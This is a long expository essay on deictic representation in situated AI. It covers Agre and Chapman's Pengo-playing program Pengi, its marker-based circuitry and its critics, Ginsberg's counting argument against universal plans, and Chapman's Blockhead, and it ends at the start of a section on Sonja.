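# Deictic representation in situated AI, from Pengi to reinforcement learning

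## Describing things by their relation to the agent

An artificial agent that uses deictic representation identifies things by their relation to it and their role in what it is doing. A game-playing program of this kind responds to "the bee I am attacking", whichever bee that is at the moment, and keeps no record that distinguishes one bee from another. The more usual approach gives every bee a name or a position on a map. Philip Agre and David Chapman developed the idea at the MIT Artificial Intelligence Laboratory in the second half of the 1980s, at first calling it indexical-functional representation. They illustrated it with Pengi, a program that plays a video game, and Agre described the theory at length in his doctoral thesis, *The Dynamic Structure of Everyday Life* (1988).

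Linguists call expressions such as "this" and "here" deictic, while philosophers more often call them indexical. Agre (1997), in *Representation and indexicality*, describes indexicality as the dependence of reference on time and place. With a word like "I", reference also depends on who is speaking. Rodney Brooks, who worked at the same laboratory as Agre, took a related approach, building robots that moved around with little or no map of their surroundings. Similarly, many agents in reinforcement learning (training by reward) receive observations from their own point of view.

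### The planning approach

Agre and Chapman were arguing against a near-consensus. In *Penguins Can Make Cake*, Chapman recalled that until about 1985 people in AI took it for granted that activity comes from making and executing plans. Agre traced this view to *Plans and the Structure of Behavior*, a 1960 book by George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram that likened a plan to a computer program and applied the word "plan" to nearly everything people do.

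A planning system of the mid-1980s had a world model, a planner and an executive. *What are plans for?* (Agre and Chapman, 1988) describes the division of labour between the last two: "the planner is smart and the executive is dumb." The world model held a symbol for each object and statements about those symbols, such as ON(A,B), which meant that block A sat on block B. The planner took descriptions of the present situation and the goal, and tried out actions on the model to find a sequence that would turn one into the other. The executive then performed the sequence, monitoring the conditions specified in the plan. When something went wrong, it stopped and returned control.

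Some executives could adjust a plan while carrying it out. Shakey, a mobile robot at the research institute SRI, had a planner called Strips and an executive called Planex. Strips passed Planex a summary of the reasoning behind each plan, so Planex could skip a step if an accident had already achieved its purpose, or repeat steps that had failed. Shakey's designers saw that making a new plan after every action would remove many of the problems of execution, but they rejected the idea because it would take too much computation. Agre thought they had understood execution better than most of their successors, who worked on constructing plans and largely neglected carrying them out.

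Agre and Chapman had several complaints about planning. It is computationally hard, and Chapman had proved that it gets harder as the descriptions of actions become more realistic. Other agents change the world while the plan is running. If the program that executes the plan is dumb, the plan must spell out every detail in advance. The complaint that matters most for deictic representation is about how symbols are matched to objects. To carry out the step PUT-ON(A,B), the agent has to determine which block on the table is A. Agre and Chapman observe that this is easy if every block has a bar code, but suitcases at an airport and cars in a parking lot are harder to tell apart, and doing so can draw on anything the agent knows. Early planners could ignore this problem because they acted on simulated worlds, and the simulator often used the same symbols as the planner.

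Agre conceded that nobody could conclusively rule out planning based on a workable compromise between realistic models and tractable computation. He also agreed that people use plans. He saw a plan as being like written directions, one of several resources a person can use when deciding, moment by moment, what to do.

### Entities and aspects

Agre calls the planner's way of referring to things *objective representation*. It picks out things by names or coordinates that do not depend on the agent, so a bee called BEE-34 keeps that name wherever the agent is and whatever it wants. He objects that this scheme draws distinctions nobody needs. An agent that uses it needs a separate symbol for every coathanger in the closet. If your roommate finishes the corn flakes and opens a new box, the agent has to register that last night's box was CFB-136 and this morning's is CFB-137.

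*Deictic representation* picks out things by their relation to the agent and their role in what it is doing. Agre's version has two kinds of unit. An *entity* is a role that a thing can fill for the agent, such as the-cup-I-am-drinking-from. An *aspect* is a condition on one or more entities, such as the-cup-I-am-drinking-from-is-empty. An agent *registers* an aspect when some part of its machinery is in one state if the condition holds and in another if it does not. The thing that fills the role can change, so the-cup-I-am-drinking-from may be a green mug today and a paper cup tomorrow. It also need not be an object, as with Pengi's the-direction-I-am-headed-in.

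Agre says that the hyphenated names are only conveniences for the theorist, not phrases in an inner language with "cup" and "I" as words. Inside the agent, a name may correspond to just a wire that carries a one or a zero, and the hyphens are a reminder that the unit has no parts. Nothing in the machinery for the-cup-I-am-drinking-from-is-empty marks it as concerning the same cup as the-cup-I-am-drinking-from-is-within-reach. Agre even doubted that entities and aspects should be called representations. *Writing and Representation* (Agre, 1988) takes written instructions, which a person must work to connect with the scene at hand, as the model case of a representation, and sets entities and aspects apart from them.

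Agre argues that the wire is about the cup because the agent keeps up a causal relationship with the cup. His example is the tea he drank at his terminal. He kept the cup on a coaster a little to his left, looked toward it when he reached for it, put it back in the same place, and carried it to the kitchen to wash. These habits kept him in contact with one particular cup, and through them the-cup-I-am-drinking-from picks it out. Agre uses the same account to answer the objection that adding the term "I" to ordinary logic would have the same effect. He grants that the sentences could be written that way, but replies that writing "I" in a formula does nothing to keep an agent in contact with its cup.

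### Passive transfer

The practical benefit lies in how an agent reuses what it has learned. Suppose that on Monday an agent learns to refill CUP-37 when CUP-37 is empty. With objective representations, the lesson applies only to CUP-37, so the agent has to generalise it by replacing the name with a variable: for every *x*, if *x* is a cup, the agent is drinking from *x*, and *x* is empty, then refill *x*. On Tuesday, a pattern matcher has to search the world model for something that fits, find CUP-38, and fill in the variable before the rule can produce an action.

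With deictic representation, an agent learns to link refilling to the-cup-I-am-drinking-from-is-empty rather than to a particular cup such as CUP-37. The same link applies when the agent drinks from a different cup another day, with no variable to fill in and no matching step. Agre says that the knowledge transfers *passively*. The agent does not need to generalise from one cup to the other because it cannot tell them apart.

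Agre distinguishes an entity from a variable whose value is the cup. A variable and its value are both inside the machine, whereas an entity relates the agent to a thing in the world. An assignment in the program is enough to set a variable, but the agent has to look, reach and put things back in their usual places to keep the-cup-I-am-drinking-from attached to the right cup. Agre admits that this can take any amount of work. At a bar, after a second round, it means keeping track of whose glass was whose. Deictic representation therefore moves some of the work from reasoning to perception and habit, and how much effort this saves depends on how easy the agent's surroundings make it to keep track of things.

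Deictic representation also looks too limited for some tasks. An agent might need to watch one especially dangerous bee among many identical ones, for example. Agre suggests trying this in a real video game by picking an arbitrary monster and following it while you play, which is next to impossible. People who have to keep track of one thing among lookalikes usually mark it or put it somewhere special. This is a fair point about people but a weaker one about machines, which can easily number each of a thousand bees when the bees are already software objects. Agre accepts that unique names are sometimes useful, and assigns them to natural language, which Pengi does not have.

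### One thing in two roles

An agent that identifies things by their roles can fail to notice that one thing fills two roles. Agre tells two stories about people to illustrate this.

In one of Agre's anecdotes, he is sitting outside a café with a newspaper and a mug of coffee. A breeze lifts a corner of the paper, so he sets the mug on it as a weight. A little later he lifts the mug to take a sip, and the newspaper starts to blow away. The mug was both the-cup-I-am-drinking-from and the paperweight, but he had not connected what he knew about drinking from cups with what he knew about holding down papers. With an objective world model, a planner could have caught the mistake, because both facts would be attached to the single symbol MUG-1, and checking the effects of lifting MUG-1 would show that the newspaper would come loose. Agre's remedy stays within his own scheme. After such an experience,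 a person may begin to register a further aspect, that the cup I am drinking from is the same thing as the weight on my papers. This works, but it has to be learned or built in for each pair of roles that might conflict.

The other story concerns a friend at a small software company who was using cocaine to work 120 hours a week. Cocaine dries out the nose, and users relieve this by sniffing drops of water from their fingertips, so the friend went to the water cooler both when he was thirsty and when his nose was dry. After somebody moved the cooler, he remembered the new location when he was thirsty, but when his nose was dry he kept walking to the old spot for a couple of weeks. If he had relied on a world model with a single entry for the cooler's location, correcting that entry once would have sent him to the new spot in both cases.

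These are anecdotes, not experiments, and almost any theory of habit would predict the water-cooler story. But they describe a particular kind of failure precisely enough to look for it in machines. A system may not apply what it learns about a thing in one role when the same thing appears in another, and nobody will notice until an event such as moving the cooler separates the two roles.

### What such an agent leaves unstated

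In *Pengi*, Agre and Chapman (1987) described their program as engaging in apparently planful activity without explicit models of the world. The strength of that claim depends on what counts as a model. Agre defined a world model strictly, as a structure inside the machine that corresponds systematically and objectively to the state of the outside world and that some process keeps up to date. A map drawn relative to the agent's own position would not qualify, because it is not objective. In the broader and more useful sense, a *world model* is any internal state from which one can work out the layout of the surroundings or the effects of actions, which includes the agent-relative map. A *self-model* is internal state that represents the agent itself, its body or its place in the world. An agent can have either without the other. For example, a chess program has a detailed model of the board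 but needs no representation of itself beyond which colour it is playing.

The philosopher John Perry's term *unarticulated constituent* helps describe how an agent without a self-model can have states that concern itself. An unarticulated constituent is something that a sentence or thought is about although no part of it stands for that thing. When someone looks out of a window and says "It is raining," the remark is true if it is raining at that place and time, yet no word in the sentence stands for the place. Philosophers dispute this example. *The Myth of Unarticulated Constituents* (2005) argues that the sentence expresses only the location-neutral proposition that it is raining, and that listeners look for a location on their own. Whichever account is right, a machine can respond to an entity that a theorist might label the-bee-chasing-me without representing the "me". It needs only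 a signal that comes on when a bee is closing in and that sets off running away. The signal concerns this agent because of where its sensors are and which body its outputs move, so the same circuit in a second agent would concern the second agent. The circuit protects its owner only while that arrangement holds. If the signals came from another agent's sensors, this one would run from bees that were chasing someone else, and it would have no internal state that could be corrected to fix the error.

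Goals can go unstated in the same way. An *implicit goal* is an outcome that a system reliably brings about in its *home setting*, the environment in which someone designed, debugged or trained it, although no internal state stands for that outcome. Pengi had tactics but no understanding of how individual actions lead to winning. When critics asked how it could look ahead without planning, Agre answered in part that he and Chapman had used their own understanding to build the tactics.

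While the setting stays the same, an implicit goal works and there is little reason to ask exactly what it is, even though several descriptions may fit the same behaviour. Before the water cooler was moved, an observer could have described the friend with the dry nose as going to the water or as going to that corner of the office, and every trip would have fitted both descriptions. For two weeks after the move, the friend kept going to the corner out of habit, which fitted only the second. Agre expected something similar of Pengi. He wrote that if the bees changed how they flew, the program would compensate to a limited extent, but a substantial change would require new representations that it had no means of forming. He did not consider this a serious defect, because he held that the everyday world is mostly benign and mostly stays as people have learned to expect it.

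One can check whether that confidence was justified by examining systems that people have built and run. The questions are what each system gained, in simpler machinery or better performance, by leaving out a model of the world or of itself, and what it turned out to have been pursuing when somebody changed the setting.

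## Pengi, a game player without a world model

Pengi plays Pengo, a video game in which a penguin and several bees try to kill each other among sliding ice cubes. Chapman chose the game. Agre was more interested in ordinary activities such as making breakfast, and he took a while to accept Pengo because, as he put it, "Your breakfast is not out to kill you." But they could not build a realistic enough simulation of making breakfast, and Pengo still let them study how a player pursues goals while the situation keeps changing. Agre and Chapman presented the program in 1987 as an example of very simple machinery producing organised behaviour by interacting with its surroundings.

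### The rules of Pengo

The player looks down on a flat board and controls the penguin with a joystick and a button. The penguin can move up, down, left or right, and can kick an ice cube that is next to it. A kicked cube slides in a straight line until it hits something. If it hits a bee or the penguin, that creature dies. If it hits another cube, it stops and the other cube does not move. Bees can also kick cubes, and can kill the penguin by getting close enough to sting it. The penguin cannot sting, so ice cubes are its only weapon. It wins by killing all the bees.

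The bees and the penguin move at the same speed. The bees tend to head towards the penguin but change direction at random every few seconds. A bee will kick a cube at the penguin if it happens to be in position, but it does not go out of its way to get there. Chapman told the podcaster Marick, in *An interview with David Chapman about the offloaded brain*, that the arcade game was no longer around when he needed it, so he recreated it from memory, somewhat inaccurately.

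Most of the entities Pengi deals with are near the penguin. Agre's thesis lists the-ice-cube-I-am-kicking, the-bee-I-am-attacking and the-bee-on-the-other-side-of-this-ice-cube-next-to-me. Agre and Chapman's paper on plans mentions the-bee-I-am-chasing, and Spector's course notes, *Situated Activity*, add the-corridor-I'm-running-along. A bee that threatens the penguin also fills a role, which Marick labelled the-bee-that-is-trying-to-kill-me. In the program itself, the bee the penguin is attacking and the bee it is fleeing share one label, the-current-bee.

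The bee on the far side of an ice cube shows why these roles matter. If the bee is closer to the cube than the penguin is, it can get there first and kick the cube at the penguin, so the penguin should move out of the way. If the bee is moving away from the cube, the move is less urgent. Both conditions are aspects in Agre's sense, and neither depends on which bee it is.

### Gates, wires and markers

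Pengi consists of a visual system, a central system that chooses what to do, and a simple motor system that receives all its commands over three wires. The central system is a network of several hundred logic gates, which Chapman and Agre simulated in software. The network is combinational, meaning that its outputs depend only on its present inputs. It has no flip-flops, the components that let a circuit hold a bit, so it cannot store a plan, a map or a record of what it was just doing.

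The design includes one small form of memory, a delay line that sends each result from the visual system to the gates again one clock cycle after they first receive it. The circuit needs the older results to interpret the new ones. It may use the same visual test for a bee on one cycle and for a gap between ice cubes on the next, and a "yes" is useless unless the circuit can work out which test it had requested. For a while the network had latches for this purpose, but the delay was enough.

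The rest of Pengi's memory consists of six markers in its visual system. A *marker* is a pointer that rests on a place or object and follows it as it moves. Pengi can respond differently to the same sensor readings depending on where its markers are. Chapman pointed this out in a dispute over how large such circuits have to be.

Markers come from a theory that the vision researcher Shimon Ullman published in 1984. Ullman proposed that people work out spatial relations in a scene, such as whether a point lies inside a curve, by combining basic operations like shifting attention, marking a location and colouring in a region. He called these combinations *visual routines* and likened each to a computer program that the brain could assemble on the spot or fetch from a library. In Pengi, Agre and Chapman kept the basic operations but replaced the programs with gates that select operations afresh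 on every cycle, so "visual routine" is only a theorist's name for a recurring pattern of selections. They also let markers track moving objects, which Ullman's markers could not do.

Pengi has about twenty of these operations, called *visual operators*. An operator whose name ends in an exclamation mark moves or removes a marker, and one whose name ends in a question mark answers a query.

| Group | What the operators do | Example |
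|---|---|---|
| Indexing | Put a marker on a thing of a given type, or on a moving thing nearby | index-moving-thing-near! |
| Marker assignment | Move a marker onto another marker's location, slide it through empty space to the next object, or remove it | warp-freespace! |
| Marker inspection | Report whether a marker is in use, what type of thing it rests on and whether that thing is moving | marks-bee? |
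| Marker comparison | Report distance, direction, alignment and approach between marked things | aligned? |
| Object comparison | Report whether two marked objects are adjacent, or have only empty space between them | freespace-between? |

The gates specify a marker to an operator with a three-bit number, enough to pick out one of six. Most of the operators' results are a single bit. On each cycle, the central system therefore receives a few bits about the objects that carry markers and nothing about the rest of the board.

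### From a marker to a kick

Agre works through a case in which the penguin kills a bee with one ice cube, starting on the first cycle of the game, when none of the markers is on anything. The marks-penguin? operator is permanently wired to marker 0 and outputs whether that marker is on a penguin. At first the output is no. An inverter turns this into a yes, which triggers an action that puts marker 0 on a thing of type "penguin". From then on the operator outputs yes, the action stays off, and marker 0 follows the penguin for the rest of the game.

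Marker 2 now searches for moving objects near the penguin, within about a quarter of the width of the board. It jumps to a new object only every other cycle, so that the circuit can test each object in the cycle between. If the object is a bee and is closer to the penguin than the bee under marker 1, the circuit moves marker 1 onto it. Marker 1 therefore stays on the-current-bee, and marker 2 goes back to searching. Agre remarks that one could add many more conditions. For instance, an attacking bee should take priority over a vulnerable one that is running away.

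Meanwhile, marker 3 goes from one nearby ice cube to another, looking for something to kick at the bee. The gates accept a cube if it passes three tests:

- There is only empty space between the cube and the bee.
- The cube is not already sliding.
- The bee is not both heading for the cube and closer to it than the penguin is.

The last test keeps the penguin out of a race it would lose. In the code that Agre prints, the test no longer applies once the penguin is lined up with the cube.

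The circuit then has to get the penguin to the side of the cube opposite the bee. One operator gives the direction from the cube to the bee, and another gives the direction from the penguin to the cube. In Agre's example, the bee is to the right of the cube, and the penguin is below the cube and to its left. The gates send the command to move up until the penguin is level with the cube, then to move right until it is next to the cube, and then to kick.

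The circuit produces what looks like a sequence of steps without a counter to keep track of them. Each command has its own conditions, and the gates check all of these on every cycle. If the bee flies out of line, the conditions for attacking it fail and the attack stops. If another bee comes closer, marker 1 moves to that bee, and the same wires now carry signals about it. This is a literal case of passive transfer, since the circuit does not change from one bee to the next.

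The markers give Pengi some inertia, because the program tends to keep dealing with whatever they are resting on. When the game gets very fast, marker 2 may not have time to visit all the nearby bees, and one of them can come up behind the penguin and sting it. Agre says he often loses in the same way.

Sharing the operators was the hardest part of building the central system. An operator can compare only one set of markers per cycle, and Pengi often had three uses for the same operator. It might have to check whether the bee was near an obstacle and, on the same cycle, whether the penguin was near the ice cube it was about to kick. Agre and Chapman built circuitry that let one use override another. Where that became too complicated, they installed a second copy of the operator. They made two copies of warp-marker!, which moves one marker onto another, because they did not have the patience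 to work out how its two uses could share one copy. A program that kept a current list of every object's position could make as many comparisons as time allowed. Pengi did not have to maintain such a list, but its designers had to do a lot of scheduling instead.

### The two-ice-cube trick

Spector's notes give the simplest illustration of how Pengi can do without plans. Suppose a player runs from a bee, hits a wall of ice, kicks through it and runs on, over and over. Two rules can produce this behavior without an explicit loop: when a bee is chasing you, run away, and when you run into a wall, kick through it. The player repeats the two actions because the game keeps producing bees and walls.

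Agre's more demanding example is what he calls Pengi's best trick. No ice cube is in line with the bee, so the penguin has nothing to kick at it. However, one cube, if kicked, would slide into a second cube and stop in line with the bee. The penguin kicks the first cube into position, goes round to its other side and kicks it at the bee.

A planner would find this sequence by simulating the kicks in its world model. It would then produce a plan with four steps: go to the cube, kick it, go to its new position and kick it again. The executive would perform the last kick because it had reached step four.

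Pengi makes the first kick because its visual operators detect an arrangement of cubes, bee and clear channels that its designers have wired to that kick. It makes the second kick because a cube is now in line with a bee. The part of the circuit that triggers this kick would attack any bee with any suitably placed cube, regardless of how the cube got there. If a bee knocks the second cube away before the trick is complete, the arrangement disappears and Pengi does something else. It also switches when a better opportunity turns up. Agre thought this was an advantage over an executive that monitors its plan, since checking a plan's conditions reveals when the plan is failing but not when another plan would be better.

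Pengi looks ahead without simulating the future. For example, when a marker is following a cube that the penguin has just kicked, the operator warp-freespace! starts from that marker, moves through the empty space in the direction of the slide and drops another marker on the first object it meets. That object is the-ice-cube-that-the-ice-cube-I-just-kicked-will-collide-with, and Pengi can examine it before the collision. Agre and Chapman objected when the researcher James Firby took them to believe that complex activity requires no anticipation of the future.

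Most of the foresight, however, came from Pengi's designers, who imagined common patterns of play and wired in a response to each situation that would come up. When Pengi makes the first kick of the trick, no signal in the circuit stands for the second kick or for a dead bee. Killing the bee is an implicit goal of the first kick, and whether the kick serves that goal depends on the rules of the game. If the rules changed so that a moving cube pushed the other one along instead of stopping, the same arrangement would still trigger the first kick. The kick would now accomplish nothing, and Pengi would repeat it whenever the arrangement came up. This is an inference from the wiring, not an experimental result. A planner would make the same mistake as long as its model contained the old rule, but correcting the rule in one place would stop it from producing the trick. Pengi has no statement about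 collisions to correct, so somebody would have to find and rewire each response that depended on the old rule.

### Where "me" is in the circuit

The names of Pengi's entities often contain "I" and "me", which refer to the penguin, but the program has no symbol for itself. Agre calls this "I" metonymic because it stands for something closely connected with the speaker, as when a driver says "I'm parked round the corner." He says a more accurate name for the-ice-cube-I-am-kicking would be the-ice-cube-which-the-penguin-I-am-controlling-is-kicking.

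The circuit represents "me" with marker 0. To determine whether a bee is close to "me", it uses an operator that measures the distance between that bee and marker 0. The number 0 is a constant, which the wiring supplies wherever an operator takes the penguin as an argument. Pengi therefore has a pointer to the figure it controls, which is a self-model in a thin sense. But Pengi found that figure by searching for something of type "penguin", without using the joystick. Nothing in the circuitry Agre describes checks that the figure under marker 0 is the one that moves when Pengi sends a command.

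Pengo requires no such check, because there is only one penguin and the joystick always controls it. Agre does not report what would happen if control passed to another figure, but it can be inferred from the wiring. If a second penguin appeared mid-game and the joystick now moved that one, marker 0 would stay on the old penguin. The marks-penguin? operator would still return yes, so the action that placed the marker would not run again. If a bee came near the old penguin, Pengi would make the new one run. If the old penguin had to move up to get in line with a cube, Pengi would send the new one up. Because the old one would never move, the command would continue until the new penguin was against an obstacle or something else on the board changed. Bees approaching the new penguin would have no special importance unless they were also near the old one.

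If the old penguin instead vanished from the board and marker 0 lost its object, marks-penguin? would be false, and Pengi would search for a penguin again, find the new one, and play on normally. But this recovery would be a lucky side effect of how the first cycle works. It would fail if control had passed to a bee, because Pengi would be searching for a penguin. If the board had two penguins from the start, the program might mark either, and nothing would make it choose the one it controls.

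The "me" in Pengi is thus largely an unarticulated constituent. Marker 0 stands for a penguin, but no part of the machine represents the fact that Pengi controls this penguin, which depends on how the game is connected. This does no harm while the connection holds, but if it changed, all of Pengi's tactics would go wrong together, although each would still be correct for the marked penguin.

### How well it played

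Agre, who called himself a beginner, described Pengi as a little better at the game than he was, meaning that it won from time to time and usually put up a good fight. Chapman was extremely good at Pengo, and did things in play that he and Agre could not describe well enough to build. By Agre's account, Pengi spent at least as much time attacking as dealing with emergencies.

Chapman later told Marick that Pengi could track more moving objects than people can, but played much worse than a reasonably competent human. He and Agre had expected to add many more tactics after the 1987 paper, but they abandoned the program with only a small repertoire because Agre had to finish his doctorate and Chapman wanted to take the research in another direction. While they were still promoting Pengi, they wrote that it "regularly does silly things" in situations they had not wired it for, but also that it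 combined its routines in useful ways they had not foreseen.

These assessments are compatible, since an admitted beginner and a competent player would judge the same program differently. Though informal, they show that a circuit without a stored plan could play a recognisable game of Pengo, but not how it would have compared with a planner given the same game and hardware. Chapman's 1989 assertion that no planner could survive in Pengo is plausible, given how slow planners were at the time, but it is not a measured result.

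Several features of the setting made the task easier, most importantly that Pengi had no real vision. Its visual operators looked up the answers in the game's own data, whereas in the design Agre describes, a video cable would run from the game to a highly parallel computer that would process the image. Agre admitted that this shortcut ignored some important issues. Pengi never had to find the edges of a bee or tell a bee from an ice cube in a noisy picture, and presumably its markers never slipped from one bee to another when the bees crossed paths.

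The whole board was also always in view, so nothing could be behind Pengi. The bees were interchangeable, so it did not matter which one the penguin attacked. Several operators had duplicates or ran for half a dozen pairs of markers at once, and Agre thought that Pengi could probably judge more spatial relations at a time than a person can. This qualifies Chapman's remark about superhuman tracking, since much of the strength was in the part of the system that he and Agre had simulated most freely.

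Agre tried to limit how much the visual system could be tailored to the game. He wanted operators that would also be useful for driving or making breakfast, and ideally ones that psychologists could find in people. An operator that picks out bees hardly seems to qualify, but he argued that "find a bee" could be replaced with "find something of this colour" without loss, because the figures in the arcade game differ plainly in colour, shape and movement. He conceded that many other design details were arbitrary, including the number of markers.

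### Is the screen a world model?

Critics asked whether Pengi's image of the screen was itself a world model. On this view, sliding a marker along an ice cube's path is a simulation, though Agre calls it visualising.

Agre conceded that the line between simulation and visual routines was less clear than it seemed, but he replied that an image on a retina makes a poor world model. It records only the intensity of light at each point, not which objects are there or how they are related. It is also not objective, because it depends on the agent's position and orientation. He acknowledged that Pengi's position and orientation never change, but said that those of other systems built the same way could.

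That admission weakens the reply in Pengi's case. Pengi views the entire board from a fixed position, so a location in its image is as good as a location on a map. The visual operators also read the game's data directly, and that data already distinguishes bees from ice cubes. Pengi's visual system thus had the same advantage as the early planners in their simulated worlds. The central system did not, because the operators never pass it the identity or coordinates of a bee. Pengi therefore stores no model of the board from one cycle to the next, and doesn't need one because a complete and accurate record of the board is available on every cycle. Agre recommended this policy, asking why anyone would maintain a model "when you can look and see". The policy depends on how much an agent can see, and few agents have a view as complete as Pengi's.

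A related suggestion was that Pengi could focus by using a small model of only the area around the penguin. Agre answered that a bee can kick an ice cube from any distance, so the dangerous object may lie outside whatever radius the designer picks.

### Are markers variables?

Another objection was that markers are just variables under a different name. Agre replied, as with entities, that a marker is tied to a thing in the world and not to a value inside the machine. He said the word "variable" could be stretched to cover markers, but it would then be nearly useless.

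The objection is stronger than this allows. The gates send a marker's number to an operator much as a program passes an argument to a function, and warp-marker! resembles an assignment that copies one variable into another. Pengi's six markers are variables if "variable" means a slot that different things can occupy at different times.

Agre can still claim that the markers are a very restricted sort of variable. Pengi cannot create a seventh marker when it needs one, and it has no pattern matcher that tries every object on the board until a rule fits. A marker also stays on its object without instruction from the central system, whereas a bee's position stored in an ordinary variable is out of date as soon as the bee moves. These differences explain how a few hundred gates could be enough. But so small a circuit depends on a visual system that can track moving objects, and Pengi's simulation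 provided that ability automatically.

### What if one bee were special?

Agre answered the objection about the one especially dangerous bee partly by pointing out that people do badly at the same task. He added that people seldom need to do it in ordinary life, because things that differ in function usually look different. He also doubted that people organize what they know about somebody by that person's name. You can run into a recent acquaintance and remember how you met and what they do for a living, but not their name.

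A marker left on the dangerous bee would follow it among any number of lookalikes. Pengi could therefore, in principle, keep track of one particular bee, or a few, though this would leave fewer markers for everything else. The existing circuit instead moves marker 1 as soon as another bee gets closer to the penguin. After that, nothing distinguishes the old bee from the rest, even if marker 2 lands on it a second later.

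This does no harm in Pengo, where the same random process controls every bee, but it would if one bee behaved differently. The test for whether a bee will beat the penguin to an ice cube compares only their distances from the cube, which works because bees and penguin move at the same speed. A bee that flew twice as fast could start from further away and still get there first, and Pengi would walk the penguin into its path. The test relies on equal speed, but the circuit has no representation of speed that anyone could update, either for this bee or for all of them.

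### Changed bees and clever enemies

Pengi's wiring explains why Agre expected it to cope with small changes in how the bees flew but not with large ones. Its gates respond to where things currently are, so a bee that turned more often would just cause the penguin to break off more attacks. But a change of strategy would require new entities and aspects, and Pengi had only the ones that Agre and Chapman had thought of. Chapman similarly thought the best criticisms of Pengi were that it was specific to its domain, did not improve with practice and was blind to certain kinds of novel situation. He regarded these as limitations of the program, not the approach, and hoped that a system able to learn new skills might overcome all three.

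Pengo is a violent game, but its rules never change, which gives it some of the benign character that Agre saw in the everyday world. Everyday life changes, but objects mostly stay where people put them, and people do a lot of mostly unnoticed work to keep their shared surroundings in order. In *Lifeworld Analysis*, Agre and Horswill (1997) later built a formal approach on this idea. They argued that an account of an agent's environment should include the conventions and invariants that agents maintain.

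Agre noted that the game would be much harder if the bees could observe patterns in the player's actions and exploit them. Pengi's play has many such patterns. It attends to the nearest bee, for example, so one bee could hover close to the penguin as a decoy while another lined up an ice cube from further away. Agre did not claim that his approach could handle such opponents. He wrote that when someone is really trying to kill you, the way you represent the world is "your Achilles' heel", and every unstated assumption behind your reasoning is a chance to catch you off guard.

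## Chapman's later programs: stacking blocks and following instructions

Pengi's circuit could stay small because its designers wired in responses to the situations that come up in one game. In 1989, Matthew Ginsberg's *Universal Planning* gave a reason to think this method would fail on harder tasks. The paper attacked *universal plans*, Marcel Schoppers's term for rules that fix in advance what an agent will do in every situation it could meet. An agent with such a plan never has to stop and replan when something goes wrong, because the plan already covers the new situation. Ginsberg argued that almost all universal plans are too big to build.

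### Counting circuits

Suppose an agent has $n$ sensors that each read yes or no, and $a$ actuators that are each on or off. Ginsberg assumes that the sensors vary independently and that their readings are enough to determine the right action. There are then $2^n$ possible situations. Any combination of actuators can be on in each of them, so there are $(2^a)^{2^n}$ different universal plans.

He then counts the circuits that could implement them. Each two-input gate can be any of 16 types. A circuit of $g$ gates has $2g + a$ connections, two into each gate and one into each actuator, and each connection can come from any of the $g$ gates or $n$ sensors. That allows at most $16^g(g+n)^{2g+a}$ circuits. For every plan to have a circuit, this number must be at least the number of plans, so $g$ must grow exponentially with $n$. With a single actuator, the two counts are equal at about 31,000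 gates for 20 sensors and about 15 billion for 40.

Ginsberg's example was a set of nine blocks that an agent has to stack to spell "fruitcake". There are more than 9!, or 362,880, possible situations. Nils Nilsson had produced a universal plan for this problem, but only by adding sensors that reported how much of the word was finished and which block to move first to clear another. Ginsberg thought Nilsson's success was hardly surprising with sensors like those.

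Ginsberg classed Pengi as an *approximate* universal plan, under which the agent sometimes takes actions unrelated to its goals. He considered this reasonable for a video game, where the player has to react quickly. But such an agent cannot do better by thinking for longer, and he suggested that the ability to do so distinguishes cognitive behaviour from other behaviour. He did not object to working out responses to likely contingencies in advance, only to the idea that an agent could have a response ready for everything.

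Chapman replied in *Penguins Can Make Cake* that the counting argument shows that an arbitrary function needs an exponentially large circuit, which is not specific to sensors and actions. By the same reasoning, vision would be impossible, since a picture has many pixels, and so would business data processing. These tasks are feasible because they are not arbitrary functions. Ginsberg made a similar assumption. A computer running a planner is also a collection of gates, and he hoped it could still plan partly because he expected the environment to behave predictably.

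Chapman's other point was that Pengi has some memory, in its markers, whereas a universal plan has none. He cited a result by John Tsotsos that certain visual computations need an exponential amount of circuitry without memory, but only a linear amount with a little memory. Memory does not refute the counting argument, because the circuit still computes a function, now from sensor readings and marker positions to actions and marker movements. But it lets an agent spread a computation over many cycles instead of looking up the answer in one.

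### Blockhead

To show how much the structure of a task can help, Chapman spent a day writing Blockhead, a program that copies a stack of labelled blocks. For example, it can copy a stack that spells "fruitcake". His demonstration used 45 blocks, which can be arranged in 45! ways, or about $10^{56}$. The circuit that chose the actions had 152 gates.

Blockhead's visual system is a small subset of Pengi's, and the program's only action is to put one marked thing on another. It copies the rightmost stack it can see, from the bottom up:

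1. It marks any block, walks the marker down until it reaches the table, and moves it back up one block. It then jumps the marker to the right, from one stack to the next, until there is nothing further that way. The marker is now on the bottom block of the model stack.
2. It reads that block's label and marks another block with the same label.
3. It walks a further marker up from the second block into empty space, then back down one. If this marker is on a different block, something is piled on the block it wants, so it moves the top block to the table and checks again.
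4. When the wanted block is clear, it puts the block on top of the copy, or on the table if the copy has not been started.
5. It moves the marker on the model up one block. If the marker is now in empty space, the copy is complete. Otherwise, the program returns to step 2.

The circuit responds to roles such as the-block-I-am-copying and the-top-of-the-pile-in-my-way. Its response does not depend on which blocks make up the pile, so the $10^{56}$ arrangements reduce to a few conditions, such as whether two markers are on the same block. Clearing a taller pile takes more cycles but no more gates.

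Unlike the sensors in Nilsson's solution, none of Blockhead's visual operators reports how much of the tower is correct or which block to move next. Chapman thought they would all be useful in other domains except the one that reads letters, and that colours would work just as well as letters. A more serious qualification is that the 152 gates do not include the visual system, which, like Pengi's, looked up its answers in the simulation's data. Chapman's doctoral thesis, *Vision, Instruction, and Action* (1990), gives some idea of what real visual hardware might require. In the program it describes, a single network for directing visual attention, at a resolution of only 16 by 16, would take well over 100,000 gates, compared with about 7,000 for the entire central system. The size of that network depends on the size of the image, not on the number of ways to arrange the blocks.

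Blockhead therefore shows that the fruitcake problem does not need an exponentially large circuit, but not that other problems are like it. Most functions have no structure that a small circuit could exploit, so someone has to check whether each task is an exception. Ginsberg also gave the example of chess, where moving one piece by one square can change the best move completely. Blockhead gives no reason to think chess is any easier.

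The small circuit also depends on the blocks staying where Blockhead puts them. Schoppers had argued for universal plans with the example of a baby who wanders around knocking over blocks. If the baby swapped two blocks in the finished part of Blockhead's copy, Blockhead would add the remaining letters and stop with a misspelled word, because none of the five steps checks that part again. Blockhead's implicit goal appears to be a correct copy when nothing disturbs the blocks, but this example shows that it is only to add the next letter until the model runs out. A true universal plan would have an entry for the disturbed tower and every other tower, which is why it would be so big.

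### Sonja

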